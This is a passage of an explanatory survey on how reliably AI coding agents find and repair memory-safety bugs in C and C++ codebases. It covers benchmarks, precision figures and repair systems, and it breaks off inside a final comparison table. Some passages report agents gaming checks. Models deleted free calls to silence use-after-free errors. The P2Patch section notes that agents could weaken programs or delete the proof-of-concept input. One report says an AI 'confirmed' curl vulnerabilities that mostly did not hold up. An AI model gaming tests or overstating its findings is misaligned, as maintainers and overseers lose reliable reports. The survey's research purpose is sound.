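# Can AI coding agents reliably fix memory-safety bugs in large existing codebases? The evidence

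## Memory-safety bugs and what counts as a reliable fix

A memory-safety bug lets a program read or write memory it should not. Most of these bugs occur in C and C++ code, which still underlies operating-system kernels, browsers, media decoders and network libraries. An attacker who controls a program's input can sometimes use one to crash the program, read secrets out of it or run their own code. Programmers have fixed these bugs by hand for decades, and AI coding agents now fix them too. A coding agent is a language model that searches a codebase, edits files, runs commands and acts on the results in a loop. Its harness is the software around the model that supplies its tools, instructions, limits and feedback. In a review of the published evidence, Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026, *SoK*) report that by October 2025 agents had found, confirmed and patched vulnerabilities in real software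 without human intervention. They also report that repair is the part of this work with the fewest measurements.

### The bugs, and why C and C++ permit them

A C program requests a block of memory of a certain size, called a buffer, and gets back a pointer. The pointer holds the block's address but doesn't record where the block ends. Writing past the end is a buffer overflow, which corrupts whatever is next to the buffer. Reading past the end is an out-of-bounds read, which may crash the program or leak data. MITRE's *CWE-119*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, notes that some people use "buffer overflow" only for writes past the end, while others use it for any access outside the buffer.

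A use-after-free occurs when a program hands back ("frees") a block of memory but keeps the old pointer and uses it later, when the memory may already belong to something else. In one example from MITRE's *CWE-416*, an error handler frees a pointer and a later logging call prints it. MITRE classes this weakness as the result of an earlier mistake, such as a badly handled error or confusion over which part of the program should free the memory.

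Concurrency bugs appear only when parallel threads run with certain timings. The most common kind is the data race, in which two threads access the same memory location, at least one of them changes it, and nothing enforces the order of the accesses. cppreference, a reference site for C++, gives the example of three threads that each add one to a shared counter. Each thread reads the old value and writes back a new one, so two threads can read the same old value and one of the additions is lost. Some concurrency bugs are also memory-safety bugs. For example, if one thread frees an object while another is still using it, the race causes a use-after-free.

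Java checks each array index as the program runs and reclaims unused memory automatically. C and C++ leave both jobs to the programmer, in exchange for speed and direct control of the machine. When the programmer makes a mistake, the language standards mostly declare the behaviour undefined, which means they place no requirements on what the compiled program does. For data races, this was a deliberate choice. *Why Undefined Semantics for C++ Data Races?*, a defence of the proposed C++ memory model, first argues that C++ can leave them undefined because, unlike Java or .NET, it does not have to contain untrusted code in a sandbox.

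### From crash to official fix

A program built normally often keeps running after an illegal memory access, so the bug goes unnoticed. Developers therefore test with sanitizers, which are checks that the compiler adds to the program. These print a report when they detect an illegal memory access or a data race, and can also stop the program at that point. LLVM's *AddressSanitizer* catches out-of-bounds accesses and uses of freed memory, and typically halves a program's speed. LLVM's *ThreadSanitizer* catches data races and slows a program by a factor of five to fifteen.

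A sanitizer can catch an error only if it occurs while the program is running, so finding a bug requires an input that triggers it. Fuzzing looks for one by running the program on large numbers of generated inputs until it crashes. The input that caused the crash becomes the proof-of-concept input (PoC), which is an input that reliably triggers a known bug. A repair usually starts from the PoC and the sanitizer's report, which gives the type of error and the call stack (the chain of functions active at the crash).

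A patch only helps users once it reaches them. For that to happen, it has to be accepted upstream, into the project's official version, by a maintainer, who decides what goes into that code.

### One overflow, two patches

Here is an invented bug in a small text-handling module. C marks the end of a text with a zero byte, so a text of `n` letters needs `n + 1` bytes.

```c
struct text { size_t len; char *buf; };

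void text_init(struct text *t, size_t n) {
    t->len = n + 1;               /* n letters plus the zero byte */
    t->buf = malloc(n);           /* room for the letters only    */
}

void text_set(struct text *t, const char *src) {
    memcpy(t->buf, src, t->len);  /* writes one byte too many     */
}
```

The sanitizer flags the copy in `text_set`, but the mistake is in `text_init`. Either of two one-line patches stops the crash. A symptom patch stops the observed crash but leaves in place the underlying error that produces the bad state, whereas a root-cause fix removes that error.

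| | Symptom patch | Root-cause fix |
|---|---|---|
| Function changed | `text_set` | `text_init` |
| Old line | `memcpy(t->buf, src, t->len);` | `t->buf = malloc(n);` |
| New line | `memcpy(t->buf, src, t->len - 1);` | `t->buf = malloc(n + 1);` |
| This copy | Stays inside the buffer | Stays inside the buffer |
| Closing zero byte | Missing from every text | Present |
| Other code that reads `t->len` bytes | Reads one byte too far | Stays inside the buffer |

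The symptom patch is incomplete, and it also damages every valid text that passes through the module. This exposes the next function that prints a damaged text to a new out-of-bounds read.

Symptom patches are legitimate as temporary workarounds, but they cause trouble when someone mistakes them for the proper fix. In *Why Not Fix It Once and for All?*, Qi, Li and Wang (2026) found 16 public vulnerability records in which the vendor shipped a quick workaround first and the proper fix afterwards.

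### Why old, large codebases resist repair

In ten lines the real mistake is easy to spot. In a real project it may be in another file, and often is. Sijwali, Lakshmanan and colleagues (2026), in *RootSink*, re-ran 1,954 recorded crashes in C and C++ projects and compared each with the developers' fix. In half of the cases the fix did not touch the file in which the program crashed. They also applied the separate pieces of each fix one at a time, looking for a single piece that stopped the crash alone. They could assign 1,162 of these pieces to a function, and 413 of them lay in functions that were not on the call stack at all. (A piece that stops the crash is not always the true repair. Two raters who checked a sample judged 68% and 92% of the locations to be the actual defect.)

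One case comes from pjsip, a communications library. In some network messages, each attribute has a length field. The decoder checked that length against the bytes remaining but didn't count the attribute's 4-byte header, so a copy three calls deeper ran past the end of the buffer. A guard around the copy would stop the sanitizer from reporting the error, but the decoder's length check is what needs to be fixed.

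Old code also depends on invariants, rules that distant parts of a program must all obey and that often nobody has written down. *PatchBench* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a bug that broke such a rule in mruby, a small implementation of the Ruby language. Its compiler places up to 14 arguments of a function call directly in registers and packs 15 or more into an array. The virtual machine that runs the compiled code therefore treats a count of 15 as a sign that the arguments are in an array. In one kind of assignment, two extra values take up argument slots, so packing should have begun at 13 ordinary arguments, but one check in the compiler used 14. With 13 ordinary arguments, the virtual machine received 15 unpacked values, treated the first as the address of an array and read memory it should not have read.

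The developers corrected the number in the compiler. A coding agent given the same bug instead added a check to the virtual machine, at the point of the crash, to confirm that the value was an array. This stopped the reported crash, but other routines that read arguments the same way still crashed. If the first argument happened to be an array, the check passed and the program computed its answer from the wrong arguments without reporting an error, a failure that is arguably harder to find than a crash.

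Even compiling an old version can take a lot of work, because each codebase has its own build system and outdated dependencies. Sijwali and colleagues tried to rebuild 60 of their records from source. They got both the vulnerable and the fixed version to build for 13, and 11 of those reproduced the crash. Researchers avoid this problem by using frozen disk images with everything already in place. Somebody repairing a bug without such an image has to get the build working first, because they can't test a patch that they can't compile.

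When a bug has sat in released code for years, the project's regression tests, the ones it already had before the fix, have failed to catch it. Tests too thin to expose the bug may well also be too thin to expose a bad patch. Li and Paxson (2017), in *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Security Patches*, estimated from version histories how long vulnerabilities stay in code before repair. The median lower-bound estimate was 781 days for buffer overflows and 573 for race conditions, compared with 230 for SQL injection, a common flaw in web applications. These problems are worse in large codebases such as the Linux kernel, which had 20 million lines in 44,000 files in their data.

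### Four meanings of "reliable"

People who call an agent's repairs reliable may mean any of four things: that it fixes a large share of the bugs it is given, that a large share of the patches it delivers are correct, that maintainers merge its patches, or that maintainers seldom have to revert them afterwards. These rates have different denominators, and one can rise while another falls.

Suppose an agent gets 100 bugs. It gives up on 60 and delivers 40 patches, of which 30 are correct. Maintainers merge 18 of the correct patches and two wrong ones that got past review, 20 in all. One of the wrong patches later breaks something, and a maintainer reverts it.

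| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Bugs fixed | 30 of 100 bugs | 30% |
| Delivered patches that are correct | 30 of 40 patches | 75% |
| Delivered patches merged | 20 of 40 patches | 50% |
| Merged patches later reverted | 1 of 20 merged | 5% |

Users received correct fixes for 18 of 100 bugs, although 95% of the agent's merged patches stood. Both figures are accurate, but the second makes the agent look more reliable. The revert rate also understates the agent's errors, because a second wrong patch is still in the code, undetected. The merge rate is an imperfect measure of quality too, since 12 correct patches were not merged, perhaps because the maintainers had no time or preferred their own fix.

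A second agent might submit a patch for each of the 100 bugs and get 50 right. It fixes more bugs than the first agent, but reviewers have to catch 50 wrong patches instead of ten. Which agent a project would prefer depends on how much reviewing its maintainers can do.

Lbath and colleagues measure correctness as the share of delivered results that the receiving party, such as a maintainer or an independent reviewer, judges correct. They separately record the share of targets for which a system delivers anything. They chose this measure of correctness partly because someone can check every delivered result, while the bugs a system misses in real software stay unknown, and partly because it gives a fair idea of how much human review the output still needs. They define a correct patch as one that removes the bug's cause without breaking the software. Such a patch must survive the PoC and the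 existing tests, but surviving them isn't enough to show that a patch is correct.

### How often people get it wrong

Human developers do not meet that standard every time either, and an agent's record means little unless it is compared with theirs. The usual figure, from Li and Paxson, is that about 7% of security fixes fail to remove the vulnerability completely. Later work, including that of Lbath and colleagues, tends to cite this as 7% of 4,080 fixes, but 4,080 is the number of commits (recorded code changes) in the dataset, and nobody inspected all of them for faults.

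Those commits belonged to 3,094 CVEs, numbered entries in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities, across 682 open-source projects. Li and Paxson searched each project's history for further commits that mentioned the same CVE or the original fix, and found more than one commit for 682 CVEs. They excluded 242 whose commits all came within 24 hours, treating each group as a single fix. They then read a random sample of 50 from the remaining 440. The first fix was incomplete in 26 cases and introduced a new error in 17, including four with both faults. Scaling these counts up to the 440 and dividing by all 3,094 CVEs gives about 7% with an incomplete first fix, about 5% with one that introduced a new error, and roughly 11% with at least one of the two faults. Because the sample was only 50 cases, sampling error would allow an incomplete rate anywhere from about 5% to 9%.

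Li and Paxson expected the true rates to be higher, because their search found only follow-up commits that named the earlier one and because flaws in recent fixes had not had time to surface. Incomplete fixes typically went uncorrected for about half a year. For bug fixes in general, they cite earlier studies that found 9% were faulty in three Java projects and 15–25% in several Linux variants.

Faulty fixes were much rarer in a newer count. Of 25,113 CVEs with open-source patches up to May 2025, Qi and colleagues classed 641 (2.6%) as having an incomplete fix and 119 (0.5%) as having one that introduced a bug. But they looked only at patches listed in the US National Vulnerability Database, and Li and Paxson had already observed that its analysts seldom add later corrections to an entry, so the lower rates don't show that fixes have improved. In the older dataset, also searching the project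 histories had nearly doubled the share of CVEs with several commits, from 11.5% to 22%.

So 7% is a rough floor for all kinds of vulnerability in all languages, not for memory-safety bugs in particular. It also covers only fixes that had already been merged, so the fair comparison is with the share of an agent's merged patches that later prove faulty. An agent's failure rate on a benchmark isn't comparable, because no maintainer has screened those patches.

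*Characteristics, Root Causes, and Detection of Incomplete Security Bug Fixes* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) collects 26 faulty security fixes from the Linux kernel. Some developers had treated the crash rather than its cause. In one case, the first fix addressed a null-pointer error that was properly resolved only when a later patch added locking. Others understood the cause but missed the same bug elsewhere, as when a repair covered several filesystems but left out tmpfs. Some made mistakes in writing the patch. Qi and colleagues describe a fix in the kernel's XFS filesystem that added an upper limit on a count but left the count as a signed number, so a huge value could be read as negative and pass the check. The correction took 18 days. In one of Liu and colleagues' cases, a developer cleared the same padding field twice instead of clearing two neighbouring ones, and the remaining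 leak stayed in the kernel for 1,564 days.

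## Measurements of how well agents find the bugs

An agent that tries to fix a falsely reported bug will change code that was working. Precision and recall measure how well a system finds bugs. Precision is the share of reported bugs that are real, and recall is the share of existing bugs that the system reports. If a program contains 50 bugs and an agent files 20 reports, 18 of them real, its precision is 90% and its recall is 36%.

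Nobody can measure recall on real software, because that would require a complete list of a program's bugs. Researchers therefore estimate it on old versions of programs, using bugs that were discovered later. These estimates leave out bugs that nobody has found yet.

### How a system filters its own guesses

Many recent systems propose possible bugs first and confirm them afterwards. *REVELIO* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes one such system for memory-safety bugs in C and C++. A cheap model reads every source file several times, with a different question each time, and lists possible bugs. Wrong guesses do little harm at this stage, so the system errs on the side of too many. It then drops guesses that are out of scope, merges duplicates and ranks the rest, favouring code that outside input can reach. A stronger model makes up to five attempts to produce a proof of concept (PoC)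 for each top-ranked guess. The system runs the PoC again in a fresh process with a sanitizer on, and files a report only if the sanitizer detects an error.

The sanitizer's report is better evidence of a bug than a model's prediction of what would happen if the program ran. The prediction may be wrong because the model overlooked a check in another file, misread a log or mistook an old crash for a new one. A sanitizer error records an illegal memory access that did happen, and a maintainer can reproduce it by running the same input. The input has to enter through one of the project's own test programs. Without that rule, an agent could crash an internal function by passing it values that the rest of the program never would.

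Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, describe a looser procedure used at Anthropic. Each agent starts from a different file, tests suspected bugs by running the program, and writes a report. A final agent then judges whether the reported bug is real and important. They credit the sanitizer with separating real bugs from imagined ones, and use the final agent mainly to remove trivial ones. When they sent Firefox's developers 112 bugs found by an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, all 112 proved real.

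A system can find bugs with high precision without running the code. Maintainers confirmed or fixed 94% of the bugs reported by RepoAudit, a research system that only reads source code, according to Lbath and colleagues. But such reports don't include an input that triggers the bug, so maintainers must check the reasoning by hand.

A crash alone doesn't show that a bug is a serious security problem. Hou and colleagues found 16 null-pointer crashes but reported them as ordinary bugs, because such crashes seldom have serious security consequences. Sanitizers also miss whole classes of error. Hou and colleagues exclude race conditions that don't corrupt memory predictably, so their results provide little evidence about concurrency bugs.

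### Revelio's recall, precision and cost

Hou and colleagues first ran Revelio on seven randomly chosen projects of 25,000 to 911,000 lines. OSS-Fuzz, Google's continuous fuzzing service, had been testing these projects for five to eight years. Revelio found 19 previously unknown memory-safety vulnerabilities, all of which the researchers checked by hand. The model fees came to about $300, or $16 per vulnerability, and a typical project took about an hour. Within about two weeks, the maintainers of four projects had confirmed and fixed ten of the vulnerabilities. The maintainers of the other three had not responded about the remaining nine.

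Measuring recall requires known bugs, so the researchers drew 100 projects from *CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 1,507 past vulnerabilities. Each project had one known memory-safety bug. Three general coding agents attempted the same task, with prompts that described the propose-then-confirm procedure. Searching 100 whole projects would have cost too much, so the researchers pointed every system at the file containing the bug.

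| System and models | Known bugs found, of 100 | Bugs reported | Reports that failed the check | Model cost per real bug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revelio (Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6) | 69 | 175 | 0% | $9.10 |
| Claude Code (Opus 4.7, partly 4.6) | 53 | 107 | 49% | $16.20 |
| Codex (GPT-5.5) | 39 | 97 | 60% | $8.96 |
| Sorcar (Opus 4.7) | 31 | 43 | 28% | $6.27 |

The researchers checked each report by re-running its input under a sanitizer. Revelio does the same before it reports anything, which partly explains its 0%. The check also rejected real bugs whose inputs didn't work, so the other agents may have invented fewer bugs than the results suggest. Even so, only 39 of Codex's 97 reports would have given a maintainer a working demonstration.

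The costs per bug are similar, but Revelio found many more bugs, so it cost more in total: about $1,600, against $900 for Claude Code, $350 for Codex and $190 for Sorcar. Some of its lead in recall could come from the longer search. A smaller experiment, which used the same model throughout, suggests that this isn't the whole explanation. Agents guided only by a prompt found 60% of the known bugs, however detailed the prompt was, and between 22% and 33% of their reports were false. When Revelio's software enforced the procedure, recall rose to 80% and there were no false reports, at nearly the same total cost as with the most detailed prompt ($118 against $116). The experiment was small, though, and the enforced version found only 14 bugs, compared with 11 for the best prompt.

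Hou and colleagues conclude that Revelio can find more than two-thirds of all the memory-safety vulnerabilities in CyberGym. A fuzzer had already found all of these bugs, which come from OSS-Fuzz, and Revelio was told which file to search. Revelio also reported 106 real bugs that were not on the list of 100, so the list omitted more bugs than it contained, and nobody knows how many others all four systems missed. Memorised answers are a less likely problem, because Revelio also came out ahead in a test with web search off, on ten vulnerabilities disclosed after the release of every model used.

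### Mythos Preview, and who chose the findings

Anthropic has published precision figures on a much larger scale. Its model Claude Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026 and at first available only to selected partners, scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects for vulnerabilities of all kinds, including memory-safety bugs. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a progress report from 22 May, the model had produced 23,019 candidates and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. Reviewers had assessed 1,752 of those 6,202 and judged 1,587 (90.6%) to be real. Six outside security firms did most of the assessments, and Anthropic did a small number itself.

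The model was less accurate about severity. Reviewers confirmed 1,094 of the 1,752 findings (62.4%) as high or critical. Carlini and colleagues reported a higher figure in April from an earlier, smaller sample, in which contractors agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of 198 cases.

The newest count is from 2 November and covers all of Anthropic's models. Anthropic (2026) lists 37,966 candidates on its public dashboard. The outside firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 6,009, or 94.2%. In May, the dashboard showed 1,726 confirmed out of 1,900 reviewed (90.8%), according to VPN Central's *Anthropic says Claude Mythos Preview found over 10,000 serious security flaws*. Subtracting the May figures gives a confirmation rate of about 96% for the findings reviewed since then.

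But Anthropic decides which findings the firms see and prioritizes those that look critical or high in severity, so the 17% of candidates the firms have reviewed are not a random sample. Carlini and colleagues describe triaging every bug themselves before sending the most severe ones to professional reviewers. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a candidate as any distinct crash or vulnerability hypothesis before triage, so untested guesses count alongside reproducible crashes. If every unreviewed candidate were false, only 16% of the total would be real. The actual share is very likely higher, but the published figures don't show by how much.

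Anthropic nevertheless applied the 62.4% rate to all 6,202 findings in May and projected nearly 3,900 high or critical vulnerabilities. The projection holds only if the assessed findings are typical of the rest. Reviewing a few hundred randomly chosen findings would test that assumption with little effort.

The firms also count a finding as real if someone had already reported the bug, or if the maintainer is unlikely to fix it, for example because the affected code is not normally reachable. Including these findings is fair when measuring whether the model was right, but it overstates how much new repair work the findings create.

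The 94.2% also does not cover all the findings that maintainers receive. By November, Anthropic had reported 5,087 findings to them, including 3,225 that no firm had checked first. Some maintainers had asked for unreviewed findings. Anthropic warns that the 3,225 may include false positives.

In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier (2026) objected in June that Anthropic was withholding details and asking the public to trust it. Anthropic does publish a cryptographic fingerprint of each finding that it has reported or plans to report. It releases the details when the disclosure period ends, so outsiders can then check them against the fingerprint. But outsiders can't recompute the precision, because the published fingerprints don't cover findings that the firms rejected.

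High precision is no longer limited to restricted models. Lbath and colleagues cite an October 2026 test in which 94.5% of the reports from DeepSeek V4 Pro, which anyone can download, proved correct. The model worked in a published harness on a production codebase.

### What the projects themselves confirmed

Maintainers' own counts aren't evidence chosen by a developer, but they mix AI reports with all the others. The best-documented case is curl, a widely used program and library for transferring data over networks. In *curl bug-bounty stats* (2024), its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, counted 477 reports to the project's reward programme up to October 2024. He and his colleagues had confirmed 15.4% as vulnerabilities and 19.4% as ordinary bugs, and rejected 65.3% as neither.

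In 2025 the share of reports that were confirmed fell to about 5%, according to Lbath and colleagues. Stenberg (2026), in *High-Quality Chaos*, blames a flood of junk submissions, which led the project to close the programme on 1 February 2026. By April the share was back at 15–16%, according to daily.dev's summary of his post, although nearly every report now showed signs of AI assistance. AI-assisted reports were therefore about as likely to be valid as reports had been before the flood. The 5% probably reflects people submitting unchecked chatbot output for a reward more than it reflects what a coding agent can find.

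A report that curl doesn't confirm as a vulnerability may still describe a real bug that needs a patch. In one week that month, the project received seven reports and confirmed one as a vulnerability. Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] April 11, 2026*, notes that the recent reports were still of high quality, but often concerned ordinary bugs or unclear documentation.

Lbath and colleagues contrast curl's 5% with a confirmed share of 97% at wolfSSL, a cryptography library. They take the wolfSSL figure from a company post about an Anthropic security initiative and do not give the number of reports, though 97% requires at least 29. Separately, wolfSSL credits Mythos Preview with findings that led to eight CVEs in a codebase of about two million lines. The gap between 5% and 97% is a poor guide to how much AI precision varies between projects, partly because anyone could send curl a report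 and only security vulnerabilities counted as confirmed, while the wolfSSL figure appears to concern findings from an organised scanning programme.

Google's Big Sleep is an agent that proposes vulnerabilities and confirms them with a sanitizer. Lbath and colleagues found 87 reports on its public tracker by October 2026, 82 of which had led to fixes. Maintainers seldom fix bugs that don't exist, so probably at least 94% of these reports described real bugs. But Google chose which findings to report, and the tracker doesn't show how many candidates Google discarded.

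In spring 2026, Mythos Preview scanned curl, and the resulting report listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. The AI had done the confirming itself, according to a comment by Stenberg quoted in *curl Removes Bug Bounties*. The website Live in the Future reports that only one of the five held up as a vulnerability, and that its severity was low. That is a precision of 20%, but from only five findings.

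Months later, Stenberg (2026) announced in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* that the 14 October release would fix 22 vulnerabilities, one of them rather significant. Some may be in code written after the scan. But if even half were already there in spring, the scan found fewer than one in ten of the vulnerabilities curl had then.

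## How a coding agent gets from a crash report to a patch

A repair agent reads the sanitizer report, reproduces the crash, looks for the cause, edits the code, rebuilds the program, replays the PoC and runs the regression tests. If a check fails, the agent uses the error output to try again. Most published systems follow this loop and try to improve one part of it.

### One repair, step by step

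*PATCHAGENT* (Yu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that runs the whole loop in a single agent. To design it, the researchers compared how a human expert and a plain agent worked on the same bug in wasm3, a WebAssembly interpreter. Both could view code, look up where a name is defined and test a patch.

The sanitizer reported an eight-byte read 88 bytes past the end of a global array, `c_operations`, and gave the crashing line, in the function `Compile_BlockStat`. The PoC made the crash repeatable; otherwise, a clean run after the patch would not show that the patch had stopped it.

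Wasm3 identifies each instruction by a number, its opcode, and looks it up in the table. A helper function, `GetOpInfo`, works out the address of the entry:

```c
case 0x00:                         /* one-byte opcodes */
    return &c_operations[opcode];  /* table length not checked */
```

If the table has no entry with that number, `GetOpInfo` returns a pointer past the end of the table. The program crashes only when `Compile_BlockStat` reads through the pointer. By then `GetOpInfo` has returned, so it does not appear on the call stack.

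The expert viewed about ten lines around the crash, saw that the pointer came from `GetOpInfo` and opened that function. There the expert recognised `c_operations` from the sanitizer report. The plain agent viewed three lines, looked up the pointer variable and never opened `GetOpInfo`.

Both then added a bounds check. The agent put its check before the call to `GetOpInfo`, with one upper limit for all opcodes. No single limit can work, because wasm3 has a second table for opcodes with much higher numbers, and a limit high enough for those also lets through bad opcodes below them. The expert put the check inside `GetOpInfo`, at the point where the code picks the first table. (As printed in the paper, this check compares the opcode with the table's size in bytes instead of its number of entries. Taken literally it would stop almost nothing, so the printed version is presumably a simplification.)

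To test a patch, the system applies it, compiles the program, replays the PoC and runs the project's functional tests. The expert's patch passed, but the agent's failed, and the agent kept writing similar patches when the researchers restarted it.

Yu and colleagues turned the plain agent into PatchAgent by adding four aids:

- It rewrites the sanitizer report, removing memory addresses and adding explanations and repair suggestions.
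- It follows definitions automatically. In the wasm3 code, a request to view the crashing line also returns the line that sets the pointer and the location of `GetOpInfo`, so one step replaces four.
- It corrects faulty requests and patches, for example by moving an edit with wrong line numbers to the code it most resembles.
- It shows the model its failed patches and tells it not to write similar ones.

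The last aid addresses the repetition seen in wasm3. In GPAC, a multimedia framework, a null string pointer crashed a copying function, and models kept proposing patches that stored a null pointer instead of a copy. This only moves the crash, because other code measures the stored string's length without checking for null. The correct patch stores an empty string.

An ablation switches off one part of a system at a time to measure what that part contributes. Yu and colleagues did this on 75 bugs with GPT-4o:

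| Version of PatchAgent | Bugs repaired, of 75 |
|---|---|
| Complete | 58 (77%) |
| Without learning from failed patches | 53 (71%) |
| Without rewriting the report | 48 (64%) |
| Without following definitions | 47 (63%) |
| Without correcting requests and patches | 29 (39%) |

The most valuable aid corrected clerical errors, such as wrong line numbers, which GPT-4o made often. Many newer agents edit code by replacing an exact piece of text, which needs no line numbers, so this gain probably doesn't carry over to them.

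On the full set of 178 C and C++ bugs, the best single model, Claude 3 Opus, repaired 85%. The paper's headline figure of 92% counts a bug as repaired if any of five models from the GPT-4 and Claude 3 families repaired it. The system also produced 33,336 failed patches, of which 45% had syntax errors, 49% failed the replay of the PoC and 6% broke a functional test. Testing patches took about three-quarters or more of the running time, so a faster model would not have sped up the repairs much.

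Some of the models' patches eliminated a use-after-free by deleting the call that frees the memory. This can leak memory, so PatchAgent also runs a leak detector and rejects patches that introduce new leaks.

### Finding the cause

*Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair* (Wang, Basque et al., 2026) examines 24 bugs that PatchAgent failed to repair in ten attempts each. In nine cases, PatchAgent never looked at the place where the developers fixed the bug. In another nine, it looked there but edited something else. In the last six, it stayed on the right line but could not write a working patch. An agent therefore has to find the right code and stay focused on it while reading the surrounding code.

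Their own system, Kumushi, gathers evidence about the cause before the agent starts. A fuzzer spends 12 hours altering the PoC and keeps the variants that still crash the program. These variants tend to reach the same bug by different routes, so the functions that run in many of them are likely candidates for the cause. Static analysis, which examines code without running it, adds functions that handle the same data.

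Kumushi then scores each function. Several pieces of evidence of the same kind add little to each other, while different kinds of evidence reinforce each other:

score = 1 − (1 − *s*₁)(1 − *s*₂)…

Here each *s* is the strength of one kind of evidence. In the paper's example of a use-after-free, a function gets 0.85 if it is on the call stack of the crash, 0.90 if it is on the stack that freed the memory, and 0.65 if it is on the stack that allocated it. The last two concern the same block of memory, so the weaker score is counted at a quarter of its value and their combined score is capped at 0.95. A function on all three stacks therefore scores 1 − 0.15 × 0.05 = 0.9925, which ranks it above any function with only one kind of evidence. The agent receives the 20 highest-scoring functions with their source code, and stops when a patch compiles, blocks the PoC and passes the tests.

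A bug in the audio library libsndfile shows how the ranking can help. The decoder crashed on a WAV file with an impossible block size in its header. OpenAI's general coding agent Codex, working without the ranking, worked out that a check on the header was missing. It then read more code, dropped the idea and guarded individual writes in the decoding loop instead. Kumushi ranked the function that reads the header first, and its agent added the check there.

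In mruby, the ranking missed the cause. The compiler had set the target of a jump and then replaced a two-byte instruction with a three-byte one, so the jump landed in the middle of an instruction. The crash came much later, in the virtual machine, and nothing in Kumushi's evidence linked it to the compiler error. Kumushi added a guard at the crash site. Codex wrote a tool to decode the compiled instructions, found the one-byte shift and traced it to a missing check in the compiler.

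Programmers often track down such bugs with a debugger, which can pause a running program and show what is in its memory. In *Agent That Debugs*, Ma, Xu and colleagues (2025) gave an agent a debugger so it could compare the program's actual state with the state it should have been in. The agent repaired 60% of the bugs in their test. *Debugharness* (Sun, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of the same name that adds a tool that records a run and plays it backwards, and another that displays the heap, the area from which programs request memory. The system also gives the model instructions for each type of bug and tells it to test a theory of the cause before editing.

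One example is another mruby bug. Mruby caches methods it has looked up, but it did not clear the cache when a program removed a method, so the virtual machine later used the outdated entry. The function that removed the method had finished long before the crash, so it was not on the call stack. DebugHarness paused the program just before the crash, found the outdated entry and traced it back to the removal. PatchAgent, which can only read code, had failed on this bug.

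Sun and colleagues tested DebugHarness on SEC-bench, a set of 200 vulnerabilities in C and C++ projects, mainly with the model DeepSeek-V3.2. The complete system repaired 89.5%. With only a standard debugger it repaired 82.0%, and with no debugger 77.0%. The extra tools helped most with use-after-free and null-pointer errors, where the bad value often originates far from the crash. They made little difference to stack overflows. The version without a debugger repaired five bugs that both other versions missed. Most of these involved compiler optimisation, which can make a debugger report the wrong line or lose track of a variable.

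The 12.5-point difference is good evidence for the debugger, because everything else stayed the same. The evidence is weaker for the paper's larger claim, a lead of more than 20 points over the best earlier system, because Sun and colleagues took the other systems' scores from an earlier paper that had tested them on only 80 of the vulnerabilities. DebugHarness also scored 92.5% with Gemini 3 Flash and 94.5% with GLM-5, but Sun and colleagues report no results without a debugger for those two models, so we don't know whether stronger models benefit less from the debugger.

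### Using earlier failures

An agent that keeps no record of past repairs can repeat its mistakes on similar bugs. *MEMREPAIR* (Liu, Lian and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that stores three kinds of experience: past security fixes from a public collection, short explanations of why its own successful patches worked, and pairs of a failed patch and the change that made it work. Before each repair, the system retrieves fixes for the same type of weakness, preferably from the same project. It consults the pairs only after a patch has failed.

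On SEC-bench with DeepSeek-V3.2, MemRepair repaired 58.0% of the bugs with all three memories and 36.0% with none. With only one memory, it repaired 42.0% using past fixes, 48.0% using explanations and 50.5% using the failure pairs. The version without memory still received feedback on whether a patch had failed and whether to look elsewhere or rewrite the patch in the same place, but that was evidently not enough to show it how to do better.

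Many of the benchmark's bugs are also in the public collection of fixes, so Liu and colleagues blocked the entry for the bug under repair and any later-numbered entry from the same project. The failure pairs, which gave the largest gain of the three, don't depend on that collection because the system gathers them as it works through the benchmark. Leaked answers are therefore unlikely to explain most of the improvement.

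Without its debugger, DebugHarness repaired 77.0% of the bugs in the same benchmark with the same model, far more than MemRepair did with all its memories. But MemRepair stops after three failed patches, whereas DebugHarness can take up to 75 steps. Comparing scores from different papers is therefore an unreliable way to tell which idea works better, even when the model and the bugs are the same.

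*P2PATCH* (Iranmanesh, Moradi Sabet and colleagues, 2026) changes what an agent must achieve before it can stop. One agent turns a description of a vulnerability into a working proof of concept, and a second agent patches the program. The first agent then attacks the patched program, looking for another input that triggers the same vulnerability. Every later patch must block all the attacks that have succeeded so far. The process ends when the first agent fails to find a new attack, or after four rounds.

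The attacker agent could cheat by weakening the program to make it easier to break, and the patcher agent could cheat by deleting the proof-of-concept input it is supposed to block. P2Patch therefore restores any file an agent wasn't allowed to change. It also distinguishes an input that ran harmlessly from one that never ran properly, so a broken build doesn't count as a successful repair.

Iranmanesh and colleagues ran P2Patch on 101 known vulnerabilities, 41 in C and C++ and 60 in Java, with Claude Haiku 4.5 in both roles. In 41% of the runs, the attacker got past a patch that had already blocked the original PoC. Some of these attacks may be variations on one another, because the software checked only that each attack worked and didn't repeat an earlier command. A system that stopped after blocking the original PoC would still have accepted all of these patches.

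The researchers tested the final patches with their own attacks, which they hid from the agents and knew the official fix would block. For each vulnerability, they calculated the share of these attacks that the patch stopped, then averaged the shares. A single pass without a PoC averaged 78.1%. Adding a PoC raised this to 80.9%, a difference that could be due to chance. Adding the attack rounds raised it to 84.7%, improving results on ten vulnerabilities and worsening none. For 40 of the vulnerabilities, the researchers had also found attacks that the official fix missed. The rounds helped more against these attacks, raising the average from 47.1% to 62.5%.

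The choice of model mattered at least as much. Replacing Haiku with GLM 5.2 raised the share of attacks P2Patch stopped, among those the official fix blocks, to 92.1%. This gain was slightly larger than P2Patch's gain over a single pass when both used Haiku. With GPT-5.6-luna, P2Patch stopped only 59.4%, mainly because human reviewers rejected 26 of its finished patches.

### Specialised systems against general agents

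Papers on specialised repair systems usually report that they beat general coding agents. These are the comparisons in which both sides used the same model and the same bugs:

| Specialised system | General agent | Model | Specialised score | General score | Model cost per bug |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatchAgent | Codex | GPT-5.2 | 71.9% | 86.0% | $0.16 against $0.86 |
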